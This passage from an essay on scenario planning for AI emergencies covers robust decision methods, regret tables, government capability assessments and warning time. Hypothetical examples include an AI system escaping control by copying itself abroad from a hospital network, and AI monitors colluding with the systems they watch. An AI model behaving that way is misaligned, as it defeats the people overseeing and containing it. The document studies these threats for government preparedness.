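Planners choose the uncertain factors, the possible actions and the results that count as failure. They also need a model that calculates what happens to a plan under any combination of the factors. They run the model hundreds or thousands of times and mark the futures in which the plan fails. Software then looks for a short description of the conditions those futures share, and that description becomes a scenario. Planners then change the plan and run the model again.

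Coverage and density measure how good a description is. Coverage is the share of all failures that the description includes, so a description with low coverage misses many of them. Density is the share of failures among the futures that fit the description, so low density means that the description includes many futures in which the plan would have worked.

For example, in the simple model of attackers and defenders from the discussion of net assessment, a hospital is exposed if it takes longer to repair flaws than open AI models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Suppose that the repair time and the open models' lag can each be any whole number of months from 1 to 12. A plan that relies on repairs then fails in 66 of the 144 possible futures.

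| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of six months or less | 72 | 51 | 77% | 71% |
| Lag of three months or less | 36 | 30 | 45% | 83% |
| Lag of six months or less, and repairs take seven months or more | 36 | 36 | 55% | 100% |

The third description is better than the second on both measures. The choice between the first and the third depends on the purpose. An official setting a signpost might prefer the first, because it misses fewer failures and needs only one measurement. The third is better for an exercise, because the plan is certain to fail and participants have to deal with the failure. Anybody could find these patterns by hand with two factors, but would need the software with ten.

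### The Colorado River

Water planners have used the method on a large scale. The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in the south-western United States. In 2010 seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency responsible for much of the river's management, began studying whether the river could meet demand until 2060. According to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022), the bureau started to explore methods for deep uncertainty with this study.

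The analysts combined many possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate, which gave 23,508 futures. Some flow sequences came from historical records or from evidence of the older climate, and others came from climate models. A computer model simulated the river month by month in each future. Two of the main tests were whether the upper states would send enough water downstream, an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over any ten years, and whether Lake Mead would stay above 1,000 feet. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

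Existing management failed these tests in many futures. For the lower states, two conditions together described the failures: an average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. The states had divided 15 million acre-feet a year among themselves in 1922, and a later treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million.

In the bureau's study, this scenario was called Low Historical Supply because such conditions had already occurred, so even someone who distrusted climate models had a reason to prepare for it. The upper states' failures occurred under a decline in flow that appeared only in projections of the future climate. The climate models also showed that in a warmer climate the lower states could be in trouble even with slightly more rain and snow than in the past, which a planner might not have guessed.

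The planners then tested four packages of measures, such as recycling waste water, removing salt from seawater and using less water on farms. One package emphasised a reliable supply and another the environment. A third combined all the measures from both, and the fourth included only the measures they shared, which gave the states a list that both sides could support. In the simulations, a manager started the next project when the levels of the two main reservoirs and the last five years' flow fell below set thresholds, so some projects went ahead only in dry futures.

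These results show how the packages performed in a model, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of real river basins managed with and without the method. Planners also don't always complete every step. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a test of a regional water plan in which the researchers proposed a way to monitor the investments already in the plan but did not formally develop alternatives to compare with it.

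### Regret

A plan can do badly in a scenario simply because every plan does. Planners who want to compare plans therefore often use regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a scenario than the best available plan would have done there. If L(p, s) is the loss from plan p in scenario s, then

R(p, s) = L(p, s) − the smallest L(q, s) among all the listed plans q.

The course slides *Lecture 04* (2025) give the equivalent formula for benefits, in which regret is the best action's benefit minus the chosen action's.

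Suppose a ministry must choose between a response team, a programme of monitoring and audit, and smaller versions of both. The losses below are invented and include the cost of each plan. Regret is in brackets.

| Plan | Sudden incident | Slow accumulation | No serious event | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response team | 20 (0) | 70 (50) | 10 (0) | 50 |
| Monitoring and audit | 80 (60) | 20 (0) | 15 (5) | 60 |
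| Smaller version of both | 35 (15) | 35 (15) | 20 (10) | 15 |

A ministry that wants to avoid a large mistake would choose the smaller version of both, because its maximum regret is only 15. It is not the best plan in any scenario, and it costs the most if nothing happens.

If the ministry leaves out the slow scenario, it will choose the response team. That plan is the best in both remaining scenarios, so its maximum regret falls to zero, compared with 15 for the mixed plan. Nothing in the calculation shows that a scenario is missing, so a ministry that imagined only sudden incidents would confidently build the team, and would lose 70 if the harm accumulated slowly.

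With all three scenarios included and the other figures unchanged, the mixed plan is the best choice as long as the response team would lose more than 35 in the slow scenario. The estimate of 70 could therefore be almost twice the true figure without changing the decision, and officials don't need to agree on whether the loss is 50 or 90.

Adding a plan to the list can also change the result, even if that plan is a bad one. Suppose the ministry had considered only the response team and the monitoring programme. The team would win, with a maximum regret of 50 compared with 60 for monitoring. Now add a ban on AI in hospitals, with losses of 95 in the sudden incident, 5 in the slow accumulation and 60 if nothing happens. The ministry rejects the ban because its maximum regret is 75. But the ban has the lowest loss in the slow scenario, so the team's regret there rises from 50 to 65, and the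 monitoring programme wins instead. An official who favoured monitoring could therefore get it chosen by proposing a ban that nobody would accept.

### What to do without a trusted model

Hydrologists can check a model of the Colorado River against decades of measured flow. Nobody has comparable records of AI crises, so a model of one would rest largely on its builders' guesses. Running it 23,508 times would show precisely what those guesses imply, but it wouldn't test whether they are right.

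Models of AI are also likely to include what is easiest to measure. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares the growth from AI that assists people with the growth from AI that works autonomously. It finds that to justify giving up the growth from autonomous AI until 2045, the benefits it did not model, which include safety and stability, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. The result is useful as a threshold, but calculating regret from the growth figures alone would always make caution look costly, because those figures leave out its benefits.

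Even with a good model, someone has to choose which futures to run. Analysts often try to be neutral by giving every value of a factor equal weight and assuming that the factors are independent. *The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty*, a study of water rights in the Colorado basin, warns that these choices can bias which factors appear most important and which policies most robust. The hospital example has the same problem. If its planners had assumed that repairs never take more than six months, the density of "lag of six months or less" would have been 42 per cent instead of 71.

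For AI, the numerical method is more useful for finding thresholds than for choosing the best plan. Officials can also look for a plan's weak points without a simulation, as in assumption-based planning. Mengesha and colleagues propose a matrix of government capabilities that builds on these principles.

### Control against distribution

A plan can work as intended in one future and do harm in another. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes this argument about AI in a July 2026 personal essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He imagines that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and asks what could have caused it. His answers include terrorists using AI to make weapons, AI systems escaping human control, a few people taking over a democracy, authoritarian states gaining the upper hand, and a "hot mess" of smaller failures, which he considers the most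 likely.

Some of these dangers are reasons for more control, such as limiting the best models to governments and trusted users or restricting open models. But control could worsen the danger that a few people will take power. That danger is a reason to distribute AI widely and make companies and governments more open about how they use it. Wide distribution, however, puts powerful systems within reach of terrorists. Barak doesn't think either extreme would end well.

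Suppose a government responds to a series of break-ins by limiting the best AI systems to a few trusted organisations. This keeps the systems from criminals, but perhaps also from hospitals, many of which can't afford full-time security staff. Barak expects AI to do that work, installing updates and watching the network day and night. He thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers, although attackers may adopt it sooner. RAND's New '90s scenario assumes the opposite, that AI is much better at finding flaws than at repairing them. A plan to restrict access depends on the assumption that AI favours attackers, so the government should include a scenario in which that assumption is false.

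Other people's reactions can also turn a reasonable precaution into a danger. In one of Barak's stories, terrorists use AI in an attack, and a frightened US government stops the general release of new models. Only the companies' own researchers and national security agencies can then use the best systems. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme, each side fears the other, and whichever believes it is briefly ahead is tempted to strike first. Barak offers this only as a rough outline, and several of the steps might not happen. But a planner who assessed the restriction only by whether it prevented another terrorist attack would miss the risk that it leads to conflict between the US and China.

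Some measures would help in most of Barak's scenarios, much like the package of shared options on the Colorado. They include better technical safety, earlier detection of new viruses, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and strong AI tools for the bodies that oversee government. He also wants companies to keep releasing their best models widely, with safeguards. Since OpenAI sells such models, that conclusion deserves more scrutiny than his general point about conflicting dangers.

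The monitoring programme in the regret table has a similar conflict, because it reduces the harm from a slow accumulation but a later government could turn the same powers against its opponents. If the ministry added that future to the table and the response team did best there, the mixed plan would keep its overall lead only if its loss there exceeded the team's by less than 50. Nobody can measure that difference, but the ministry can reduce it by limiting what monitors may record and how long they may keep it. Barak suggests letting only AI monitors, not people, read users' data, under strict rules about what they can report.

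Barak's suggestion depends on the monitors not cooperating with the systems they watch. He thinks current models don't cooperate in this way but accepts that this could change, and in RAND's AGI Coup scenario they do. A ministry that relied on AI monitors would need a signpost for such cooperation, perhaps a monitor failing to report a violation that inspectors planted. It would also need enough human auditors to keep checking the most important systems if it had to switch the monitors off.

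## Deriving government capabilities from a deliberately varied set

A government can write a varied set of scenarios, work out what it would have to do in each, and invest in the capabilities that recur. For example, a ministry might keep human auditors in case its AI monitors fail. Those auditors would also be useful if a developer falsified its records, or if several hospitals lost their networks for unknown reasons. These scenarios have little in common, but all of them require people to investigate directly. Unlike the search for failures, this method doesn't need an existing plan.

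The main argument for deriving capabilities from a varied set of scenarios is that no scenario will happen as written. Planners who imagine the hospital break-in will probably get the developer, the month and the hospital wrong, but they can still be right that somebody must trace the system and have the authority to stop it. The UK Government already keeps stockpiles and expert response teams because they are useful whatever the cause of an emergency. *Building a Contingency Menu*, an article on American homeland security, recommends against planning exclusively around either known threats or scenarios when facing an adaptive opponent such as a terrorist group.

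A capability here is something a government can do to a given target in a crisis, such as shutting down a data centre. Capability-based planning derives a list of capabilities from a set of scenarios. The US Department of Homeland Security adopted the method from the Pentagon in 2004.

### Fifteen American scenarios

In December 2003 President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set a national preparedness goal covering terrorist attacks, accidents and natural disasters. The department started with 15 National Planning Scenarios, which the president's Homeland Security Council had developed. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes the steps that followed.

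For each scenario, officials listed the tasks the response would require. They merged the lists and removed duplicates, which left more than 1,600 tasks. They picked out about 300 critical ones, such as those that prevent deaths, and grouped these into the 36 capabilities of the Target Capabilities List. In the influenza scenario, for example, the critical tasks include coordinating medical services, immunising people and controlling public information. One of the resulting capabilities is mass prophylaxis, or protective treatment for a whole population, and its standard is to reach everyone affected in time to prevent deaths. The same capability would be useful after an anthrax attack, another of the 15 scenarios.

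Officials wanted "a minimum number of credible scenarios", according to the introduction to the *National Planning Scenarios* (2006). They left out events whose demands another scenario already covered, and events they thought the country could already handle. They excluded floods, the most frequent natural disaster in the United States, as well as industrial and transport accidents. Unlike the British rule of 2019, which compares how much damage events do, this test for duplicates compares what events require.

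The resulting set was unbalanced, however. Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. *The National Preparedness System* (Bea 2005), a Congressional Research Service report, quotes the department's explanation that weapons of mass destruction were the gravest threat and generally the one for which the country was least prepared. Officials also told GAO that they had extensive experience and data on natural disasters but nothing comparable on terrorism.

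The large number of terrorism scenarios skewed the list of capabilities less than one might expect. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities were useful for both attacks and disasters. The other six mainly concerned preventing attacks, through means such as intelligence that cannot prevent an earthquake. A capability was listed if even one scenario required it, so the hurricane scenario was enough to keep evacuation on the list despite the dozen terrorist attacks.

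The spending was much more heavily focused on terrorism. Over four years the department awarded 11.3 billion dollars to state and local governments, primarily to prepare for terrorism. According to Bea, the 2005 rules also required exercises under certain grant programmes to use a terrorist scenario. Local emergency services told GAO that the grants focused too heavily on terrorism, and they tried to buy equipment they could also use in more ordinary emergencies. Congress and the president had both told the department to give terrorism special emphasis, so the scenarios were not the only cause.

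Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, the month after GAO completed its report. One of the 15 scenarios was a hurricane of the highest category hitting a major city, with 1,000 deaths and a million people evacuated. But listing evacuation as a capability does not mean that any city can carry it out yet. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reported that the department agreed only that year, after complaints from emergency services, to shift its focus from preventing attacks to preparing for all hazards. The article predicted years of argument over how far the department's policies had helped or hindered the response to Katrina.

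Bea also raises the opposite worry, that planners who look only for shared needs will miss those specific to one kind of event. After a bombing, a second team of terrorists may be waiting for the ambulance crews, and a chemical attack requires decontamination. AI incidents have specific needs too, such as tracing a system to the company that runs it. The American set had one cyber scenario, an attack on the financial system with no casualties. Officials who derived capabilities from it would have had no reason to ask how a hospital treats patients when its network is down. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the set also stayed fixed and kept shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

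### The British assessment of 23 capabilities

The British government does something similar in its National Capabilities Assessment. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities, according to the Cabinet Office. Officials compared what the government could do with what it would need in the reasonable worst cases it plans for. For the first time, a dedicated team had the job of challenging the findings, with support from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office says the government is dealing with the systemic weaknesses that emerged. The assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these weaknesses concern AI.

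Officials have also assessed local capabilities, including evacuation and shelter, telecoms and cyber response. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government describes a further exercise in which the Cabinet Office mapped existing plans and capabilities to see how they would cope with cascading impacts, where one failure causes another. For example, a hospital could lose its network and then be unable to order drugs.

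This kind of assessment can find only the gaps that its scenarios expose. If its worst cases come from the same ranking as the national register, which has no entry for a runaway AI system, the 2026 sessions could not have shown whether anyone can stop one. Mengesha and colleagues think the assessment would suit their method because it already has the procedures and lacks only the AI scenarios. They also point out that nobody in government is responsible for working out which AI capabilities departments collectively need.

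### Planning for one AI threat at a time

Earlier work on AI emergencies examined threats one at a time. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) chose three for the US government to consider: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor who steals a powerful model, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They wrote a scenario for each, asked how the government could detect and respond to it, and looked for gaps.

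In the first scenario, a company's new system makes AI research ten times faster. Some employees think this endangers national security, but they don't know whom in government to contact. Two of the ten recommendations would help these employees directly: regular government interviews with staff at AI companies, and a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency. The other recommendations include resident inspectors, emergency drills and a clearer division of responsibilities between agencies.

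Wasil and colleagues covered three classes of threat, so Mengesha and colleagues are unfair to say that this study, like other earlier ones, examined one class in depth and ignored the rest. A better criticism is that with only one scenario for each threat, readers can't tell which needs come from the threat and which come from the details of the story. If the company in the first scenario had itself reported the danger, the hotline would have looked less important. All three scenarios also rest on the same five assumptions, for example that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's means of controlling them. So a measure that helps in all three may do so because the scenarios resemble one another.

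### The 2026 pilot

Mengesha and colleagues, who published their pilot in August 2026, argue that much AI regulation takes a capable government for granted. California, for instance, has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, but a report is of little use unless the officials who receive it can check it and make somebody act. Mengesha and colleagues ran the pilot to work out what those officials need.

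It covers four classes of threat. Within each class, scenarios vary along three axes, and each axis has two ends.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many have the AI capability | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | Somebody does or does not intend the outcome | Actor has or lacks authority to use the AI this way | AI acts alone or a person approves |
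| AI and biology | Somebody does or does not intend the outcome | Actor has or lacks authority to use the AI this way | Few or many have the AI capability |
| AI and cyber attack | Somebody does or does not intend the outcome | Few or many have the AI capability | AI acts alone or a person approves |

The design calls for a scenario for every combination of ends, which avoids both the vote and the cull that the British and European teams used. The hospital break-in would fit in the cyber class, as an unintended outcome from an AI system that acts alone and that only one company has. The team would also have to write a scenario for the neighbouring combination, in which the outcome is still unintended but thousands of people are running copies of the system. Four classes with eight combinations each would make 32 scenarios, but the paper counts 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations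 apparently have none of their own.

In the pilot, each capability is a function paired with a target, such as containing and cutting off a deployed AI system. The same function can require different powers for different targets. To contain a model, officials have to stop a file from circulating, but to contain computing power they have to shut down machines. The full list has 65 such pairs, and raters answer five questions about each pair in each scenario.

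| Criterion | Question | Possible ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | Negligible, partial or major |
| Externalities | How much damage would using it do? | Low, significant or severe |

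If a capability is not applicable, raters leave the other answers blank. They rate effectiveness and externalities separately, so the ratings can show that a capability is both very useful and very harmful, which a single score would hide.

The answers depend on when the government acts, so raters divide each scenario into points in time. They look for the earliest point at which the need exists, a government acting in good faith would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. Suppose an AI system enters the hospital's network at two in the morning, officials find out at nine, and the system copies itself abroad at noon. Raters would judge a cut-off as if it happened at nine, because nobody knew of the need before then. They would also judge whether the government could improvise the cut-off before noon, when delay would start to make the result worse.

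Raters also assume that the government lacks capabilities that would normally come earlier, such as detection, but has later ones, such as repairing the damage. This makes ratings more consistent, though no real government is likely to have exactly that mixture.

### From ratings to priorities

The ratings don't say what to buy first, so the pilot applies several decision rules to them. Under the no-regret rule, a scenario counts in a capability's favour if the capability is applicable, at least partly effective, and no worse than significant in its externalities. For a capability c and a set of scenarios s, the no-regret count is

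N(c) = Σₛ [applicable, effectiveness ≥ partial, externalities ≤ significant],

where each bracket is worth 1 if everything in it is true and 0 otherwise. The name is looser than the idea of regret in the comparison of plans, because nobody subtracts the result of the best alternative.

Another rule picks out the capabilities that a response cannot do without. A capability is binding in a scenario if it is applicable, necessary and at least partly effective. A government that wants insurance also has to ask what it can't improvise once the crisis has begun. One way to count this from the same ratings is

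I(c) = Σₛ [applicable, necessary, effectiveness ≥ partial, not deployable].

This count ignores externalities, on the reasoning that a government may accept serious damage if its response would otherwise fail.

The six hospital scenarios that passed the consistency check can serve as an example. The capability is disconnecting the machines an AI system runs on, and the ratings are invented.

| Scenario | Applicable | Effectiveness | Necessary | Externalities | Deployable | N | I |
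|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machines, admits, can stop it | No | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's machines, admits, needs help | Yes | Major | Yes | Low | No | 1 | 1 |
| Developer's machines, denies, can stop it | Yes | Major | No | Significant | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Developer's machines, denies, needs help | Yes | Major | Yes | Significant | No | 1 | 1 |
| Also abroad, admits, needs help | Yes | Partial | No | Significant | No | 1 | 0 |
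| Also abroad, denies, needs help | Yes | Partial | Yes | Severe | No | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | | | | 4 | 3 |

The last two rows differ because of the developer's records. If the developer admits the system is its own, its records show which rented machines abroad hold copies, and the owners of those machines can close the account. If it denies this, officials might have to disconnect a whole data centre and cut off thousands of customers unconnected to the break-in. The no-regret count excludes that case because the damage is severe, while the insurance count includes it because nothing else would work.

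Appointing one official in advance to lead the government's response would help a little in all six scenarios and harm nobody, so its no-regret count would be six. It would rank above disconnection even if it never decided the outcome, because the rule counts partial and major effectiveness equally. The counts also exclude price, so a capability with a high count could still be a waste of money. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their ratings rank capabilities by priority but don't show how a government should divide its budget.

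### What the pilot found

The team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each judgement. It judged that a government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance rather than improvise them. Scenarios called for a capability that nobody could improvise in 62 per cent of cases for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyber attack. The proposed explanation is that governments already have institutions for disease and cyber attack that can absorb part of the work.

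Coordination capabilities ranked highest under most of the decision rules. The bias towards mild but widely useful measures may explain some of this, but probably not all, because coordination also appears in the scenarios with the fewest binding capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend two inexpensive steps: choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, and checking which contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators would work in an emergency. They note that in the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, governments built such networks only after the crisis had begun.

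Loss-of-control scenarios made the heaviest demands, with up to 12 of the 13 capabilities necessary at once. Taken literally, this means that a government with 11 of the 12 would fail, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that a partial set may be worth nothing. That would discourage a minister who can afford only three, but the value of a partial set depends on what counts as success. One missing capability could ruin an attempt to stop the AI system, but if the aim is also to keep patients alive, a hospital that can work without its network saves lives even if nobody traces the system. Yes-or-no ratings of necessity don't record such partial successes.

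At the other extreme, a scenario in which one actor wins the race to AGI had no binding capabilities, meaning that none of the 13 rated capabilities would have been decisive. One of the 52 unrated capabilities might be, so all these counts are minimums.

### How far the results depend on the library

When several published scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe one. This is reasonable if responding to a severe event takes everything that responding to a milder one does, and more. But different events can require different kinds of response, as influenza and COVID-19 did. Using only severe scenarios could also lead planners to favour drastic powers over modest ones.

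The results partly answer this. The team separated scenarios that threaten human existence from those that would be globally catastrophic, and nine of the 13 capabilities passed the no-regret test in at least one of the latter. The other four passed only in existential scenarios, and all four were for containing computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. The choice of severe scenarios therefore matters most for the most intrusive powers. The comparison doesn't cover an incident at one hospital, for which disconnection has a no-regret count of four out of six in the table above. Those ratings are invented, but they suggest that containment might rate differently in smaller crises, where officials have less to switch off.

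The choice of axes also affects the results. None of them covers whether the developer cooperates, even though this changed half the answers in the hospital example. Mengesha and colleagues reply that choosing the classes and axes openly discloses bias but doesn't remove it, and that another team would draw up a different library. The pilot didn't test how much this matters, but a government could do so fairly easily by replacing an axis and checking whether the same capabilities still rank highest.

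Ranking capabilities by how many scenarios call for them also makes the result depend on the mix of scenarios. The American list mostly avoided this because a capability needed only one scenario to be included. If officials had ranked capabilities by count, investigating terrorists would have scored 12 out of 15 because of how the set was composed. Mengesha and colleagues concede that weighting every scenario equally is not neutral, because the make-up of the library then determines the weighting. They prefer this to explicit weights, which would bring back the predictions the method is meant to avoid.

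Four of the five contributors collected the sources, wrote up the library's scenarios and rated the capabilities, so a belief that AI systems will be hard to contain could have influenced both the scenarios and the scores. The paper accepts that ratings reflect the raters' prior views, especially for things no government has ever tried. It has raters give their reasons before their scores, which lets other people challenge a score but doesn't supply a second opinion. More raters would help, but the full matrix has 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario, with five questions each, so one rater could have to give as many as 9,100 answers. Language models could do some of the rating once someone had checked their answers against those of experts.

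The ratings also assume a generally competent government rather than a particular country's. A cut-off is easier for a state that has the data centres on its own territory, so each government would have to compare the list with what it can already do. The pilot can show which capabilities a government should have, such as being able to disconnect a data centre, but not which events should lead it to start building them.

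Mengesha and colleagues compared their library with the five British AI worlds and found that every scenario could occur in at least two of them. They conclude that the capabilities are no-regret even under the government's own uncertainty. That conclusion is too strong, because a scenario possible in two worlds may be impossible in the other three. Only about 14 per cent of the library fits Slow Burn, where AI progresses slowly and has little autonomy. The comparison also counts weakened versions of scenarios, and they describe it as a first pass.

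In the Slow Burn world, a government would hardly regret having a lead institution and a list of contacts, because they would cost so little. It might well regret paying for specialist teams to contain systems that never become hard to contain. A government that considers Slow Burn plausible could write eight scenarios for that world and rate the same 13 capabilities against them. These 104 additional assessments would show which of the expensive capabilities are still worth having.

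## Gradual escalation, surprise and warning time

A team that can disconnect a data centre is useful only if officials send it in time. They might not learn about a runaway AI system until it has copied itself abroad. They might also watch small faults accumulate in hospital networks for a year without sending the team, because doing so never seemed justified on any given day. Planners disagree about how many of their scenarios should cover each kind of failure.

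Sudden crises are easier to use in planning than slow ones. People can imagine them easily because they start at a particular time and place, and an exercise about one fits into an afternoon. A minister can justify the cost by pointing to the people who would die that night, whereas a slow crisis may do too little damage in any one month to mention in a budget speech.

A more serious argument for concentrating on sudden crises is that slow ones leave time to improvise. In three years a government can pass a law and train people, while in three hours it can use only what it already has. The argument's weak point is that it assumes governments use the time. If a ministry makes this assumption and is wrong, it will not see the mistake in its calculations, just as the response team looked like the perfect choice once the ministry had dropped the slow scenario from its regret table.

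### Three kinds of onset

In a sudden crisis, serious harm follows the first noticeable sign within hours or days. In gradual escalation, the harm grows over months or years in steps, none of them much worse than the last. A crisis can also be slow and then sudden. The conditions for harm build up while patients or customers notice very little, until one event triggers the harm.

| Onset | In the hospital | Why people respond badly |
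|---|---|---|
| Sudden | An AI system shuts down the network overnight | Nobody on duty has the authority to disconnect it |
| Gradual | Departments lose their computers one at a time over six months | Each department blames its old machines |
| Slow, then sudden | Over three years the hospital hands its drug orders and staff rotas to an AI system, then loses the system in a day | Nobody who knew the old procedures still works there |

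Britain divides risks into acute and chronic, but a crisis that builds slowly and then escalates suddenly does not clearly fit either category. Such a crisis needs years of attention as well as an emergency plan.

How sudden a crisis seems also depends on who is watching. An AI developer's engineers might see odd behaviour in their records for months before the system causes a crisis one night at a hospital. The crisis will surprise the hospital unless the engineers have a reason to tell somebody what they saw. Planners should therefore record, for each scenario, who could have seen the first sign.

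### Whether a plan has enough time

Warning time is the time between the first sign that anyone could notice and serious harm. A plan can prevent the harm only if

W > D + C + A,

where W is the warning time, D is how long officials take to detect the problem, C is how long they take to decide what to do, and A is how long they need to do it.

The earlier break-in began at two in the morning and spread abroad at noon, which gives ten hours of warning. Officials who find out at nine have three hours left. If ministers need two hours to meet and agree, and engineers need two more to disconnect the machines, the plan takes an hour too long. If a duty official could give the order within 15 minutes, the machines would be disconnected with 45 minutes to spare.

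More warning doesn't guarantee success. Suppose that departments gradually lose their computers and have to stop operations after 26 weeks. Nobody connects the faults until week 20. The government then takes eight weeks to decide how to respond, because nothing forces it to decide sooner, and a repair team needs another two. The repair is finished in week 30, four weeks too late.

| Case (invented figures) | Warning time | Detect | Decide | Act | Time to spare |
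|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in, ministers decide | 10 hours | 7 | 2 | 2 | −1 hour |
| Break-in, duty official decides | 10 hours | 7 | ¼ | 2 | ¾ hour |
| Slow faults, nobody looking | 26 weeks | 20 | 8 | 2 | −4 weeks |
| Slow faults, audit every 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 13 at most | 8 | 2 | At least 3 weeks |

Officials can make the plan work by deciding faster in the break-in and by auditing on fixed dates in the slow case. The table shows how often they must audit. If the decision takes eight weeks and the repair takes two, audits must be less than 16 weeks apart.

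Nobody knows in advance how much warning there will be of an AI crisis, but officials can time the other three steps in an exercise. The total is the shortest warning time in which their plan could work. For the break-in with ministers deciding, it is 11 hours. A scenario set should include at least one crisis with less warning than that, so that planners have to think about what they would do after the plan failed.

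### Two nuclear attacks, with and without warning

American planners compared different amounts of warning as early as 1956. On 23 January that year, the group that evaluated nuclear war for President Eisenhower briefed him on two imagined Soviet attacks. In one, the United States had no warning until the bombers reached its northern radar line. In the other, it had about a month's warning that an attack was coming but did not know the day.

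Eisenhower recorded in his diary that American losses did not differ significantly, because the country could do little in a month to disperse people and industry or improve its defences. In the passage that Skypek quotes, the economy collapsed almost totally for at least six months, and about 65 per cent of the population needed medical care, which most of them had no chance of getting.

The group's next report made a similar but more detailed comparison for a war in 1959. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for Admiral Radford* (1956), written for the chairman that November, summarises it.

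| | Strategic surprise | Full alert |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the attack | None | 20 days of international tension |
| Radar warning for American strike forces | Two to six hours | Two to six hours |
| Bombers in the first American wave | 642 | 2,051 |
| American deaths | More | Fewer |
| Damage to the United States | National government virtually wiped out; power and transport severely damaged | Same general scale, but a better chance that government survives |

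Twenty days of tension more than tripled the number of bombers that could retaliate at once, but did much less to protect American cities. According to the memorandum, air defences could not prevent devastation even on full alert. Three weeks' notice was enough to prepare bombers, which takes days, but not to build an effective air defence, which takes years.

According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), the 1957 report compared four attacks in an imagined war in 1960. Three were surprise attacks that caught American forces at different levels of readiness. When air defences were highly ready, estimated American deaths fell from 85 million to 46 million. These figures come from war games that nobody could test, and one revised estimate could change them a great deal. Between the 1955 and 1956 reports, the estimated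 explosive power that the Soviets could deliver on the United States rose from 700 megatons to about 5,000. But comparing two ways a war could start within one report is still informative, because most of the other assumptions stay the same.

Acting on too little warning can also do harm. According to the National Security Archive, a 1954 study by a forerunner of the group estimated that evacuation would cut deaths in industrial areas from 9.6 million to 4.4 million in a high-altitude attack, but raise them from 3.1 million to 5.1 million in a low-altitude attack. The likely reason is that radar picks up low-flying bombers later, so people would still have been on the roads when the attack came.

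AI planners could apply the method with little effort by writing two versions of the hospital break-in, one with no notice and one with 20 days' notice that criminals have stolen a powerful model. If the harm to the hospital is the same in both versions, its plan makes no use of the warning. More monitoring would then be wasted until the hospital had something useful to do with the extra time, such as calling in staff who have practised working on paper.

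### Warnings that people had and did not use

American officials had a good deal of warning before Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the standard example of surprise. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, examined what they knew. They had broken Japan's diplomatic code, and on 27 November Washington sent its Pacific commanders a message it called a war warning. The army commander in Hawaii took this to mean sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb.

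On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators on Oahu detected a large group of aircraft about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell. They reported it to an inexperienced officer, who assumed the aircraft were American bombers due from California, so nobody decided how to respond.

Wohlstetter argued that the useful signs, which she called signals, arrived among many more irrelevant or misleading ones, which she called noise. Historians can pick out the signals because they know what happened next. It is therefore risky to conclude that officials simply needed more information, since collecting more signals usually means collecting more noise.

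In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Thomas Schelling warned against confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable. He thought planners find an event strange because they have never studied it, take its strangeness as a sign that it is unlikely, and so never study it. He also observed that surprise often results from responsibility so vague that everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with the problem. A hospital might leave a strange fault to the ministry while the ministry leaves it to the developer.

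Slow crises can lead officials to make a different mistake, assuming that a familiar problem is harmless. Staff who have seen computers fail every winter will not find another failure strange. A set of scenarios full of vivid surprises corrects the error that Schelling described but gives officials no practice in avoiding this one.

In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts focused on leaders rather than the analysts who advise them. He argued that governments usually have some warning before an attack but respond too late. Leaders delay because the evidence is ambiguous, a strong response costs money and might provoke the enemy, and waiting another day always seems reasonable.

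In the spring of 1973, Israel reacted to signs of war with expensive preparations, and no war came. When Egyptian and Syrian forces gathered again in October, Israel's leaders ordered a full mobilisation only a few hours before the attack. They also chose not to strike first, partly because they would need American support and did not want to be blamed for starting a war.

Betts's argument weakens the case for improvising responses to slow crises. If leaders hesitate when tanks are gathering at the border, they will probably hesitate longer over a trend in hospital computer faults. But historians study warnings that preceded wars far more than similar warnings that no war followed, so his cases underrepresent leaders who were right to wait.

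### Two intervals from 2026

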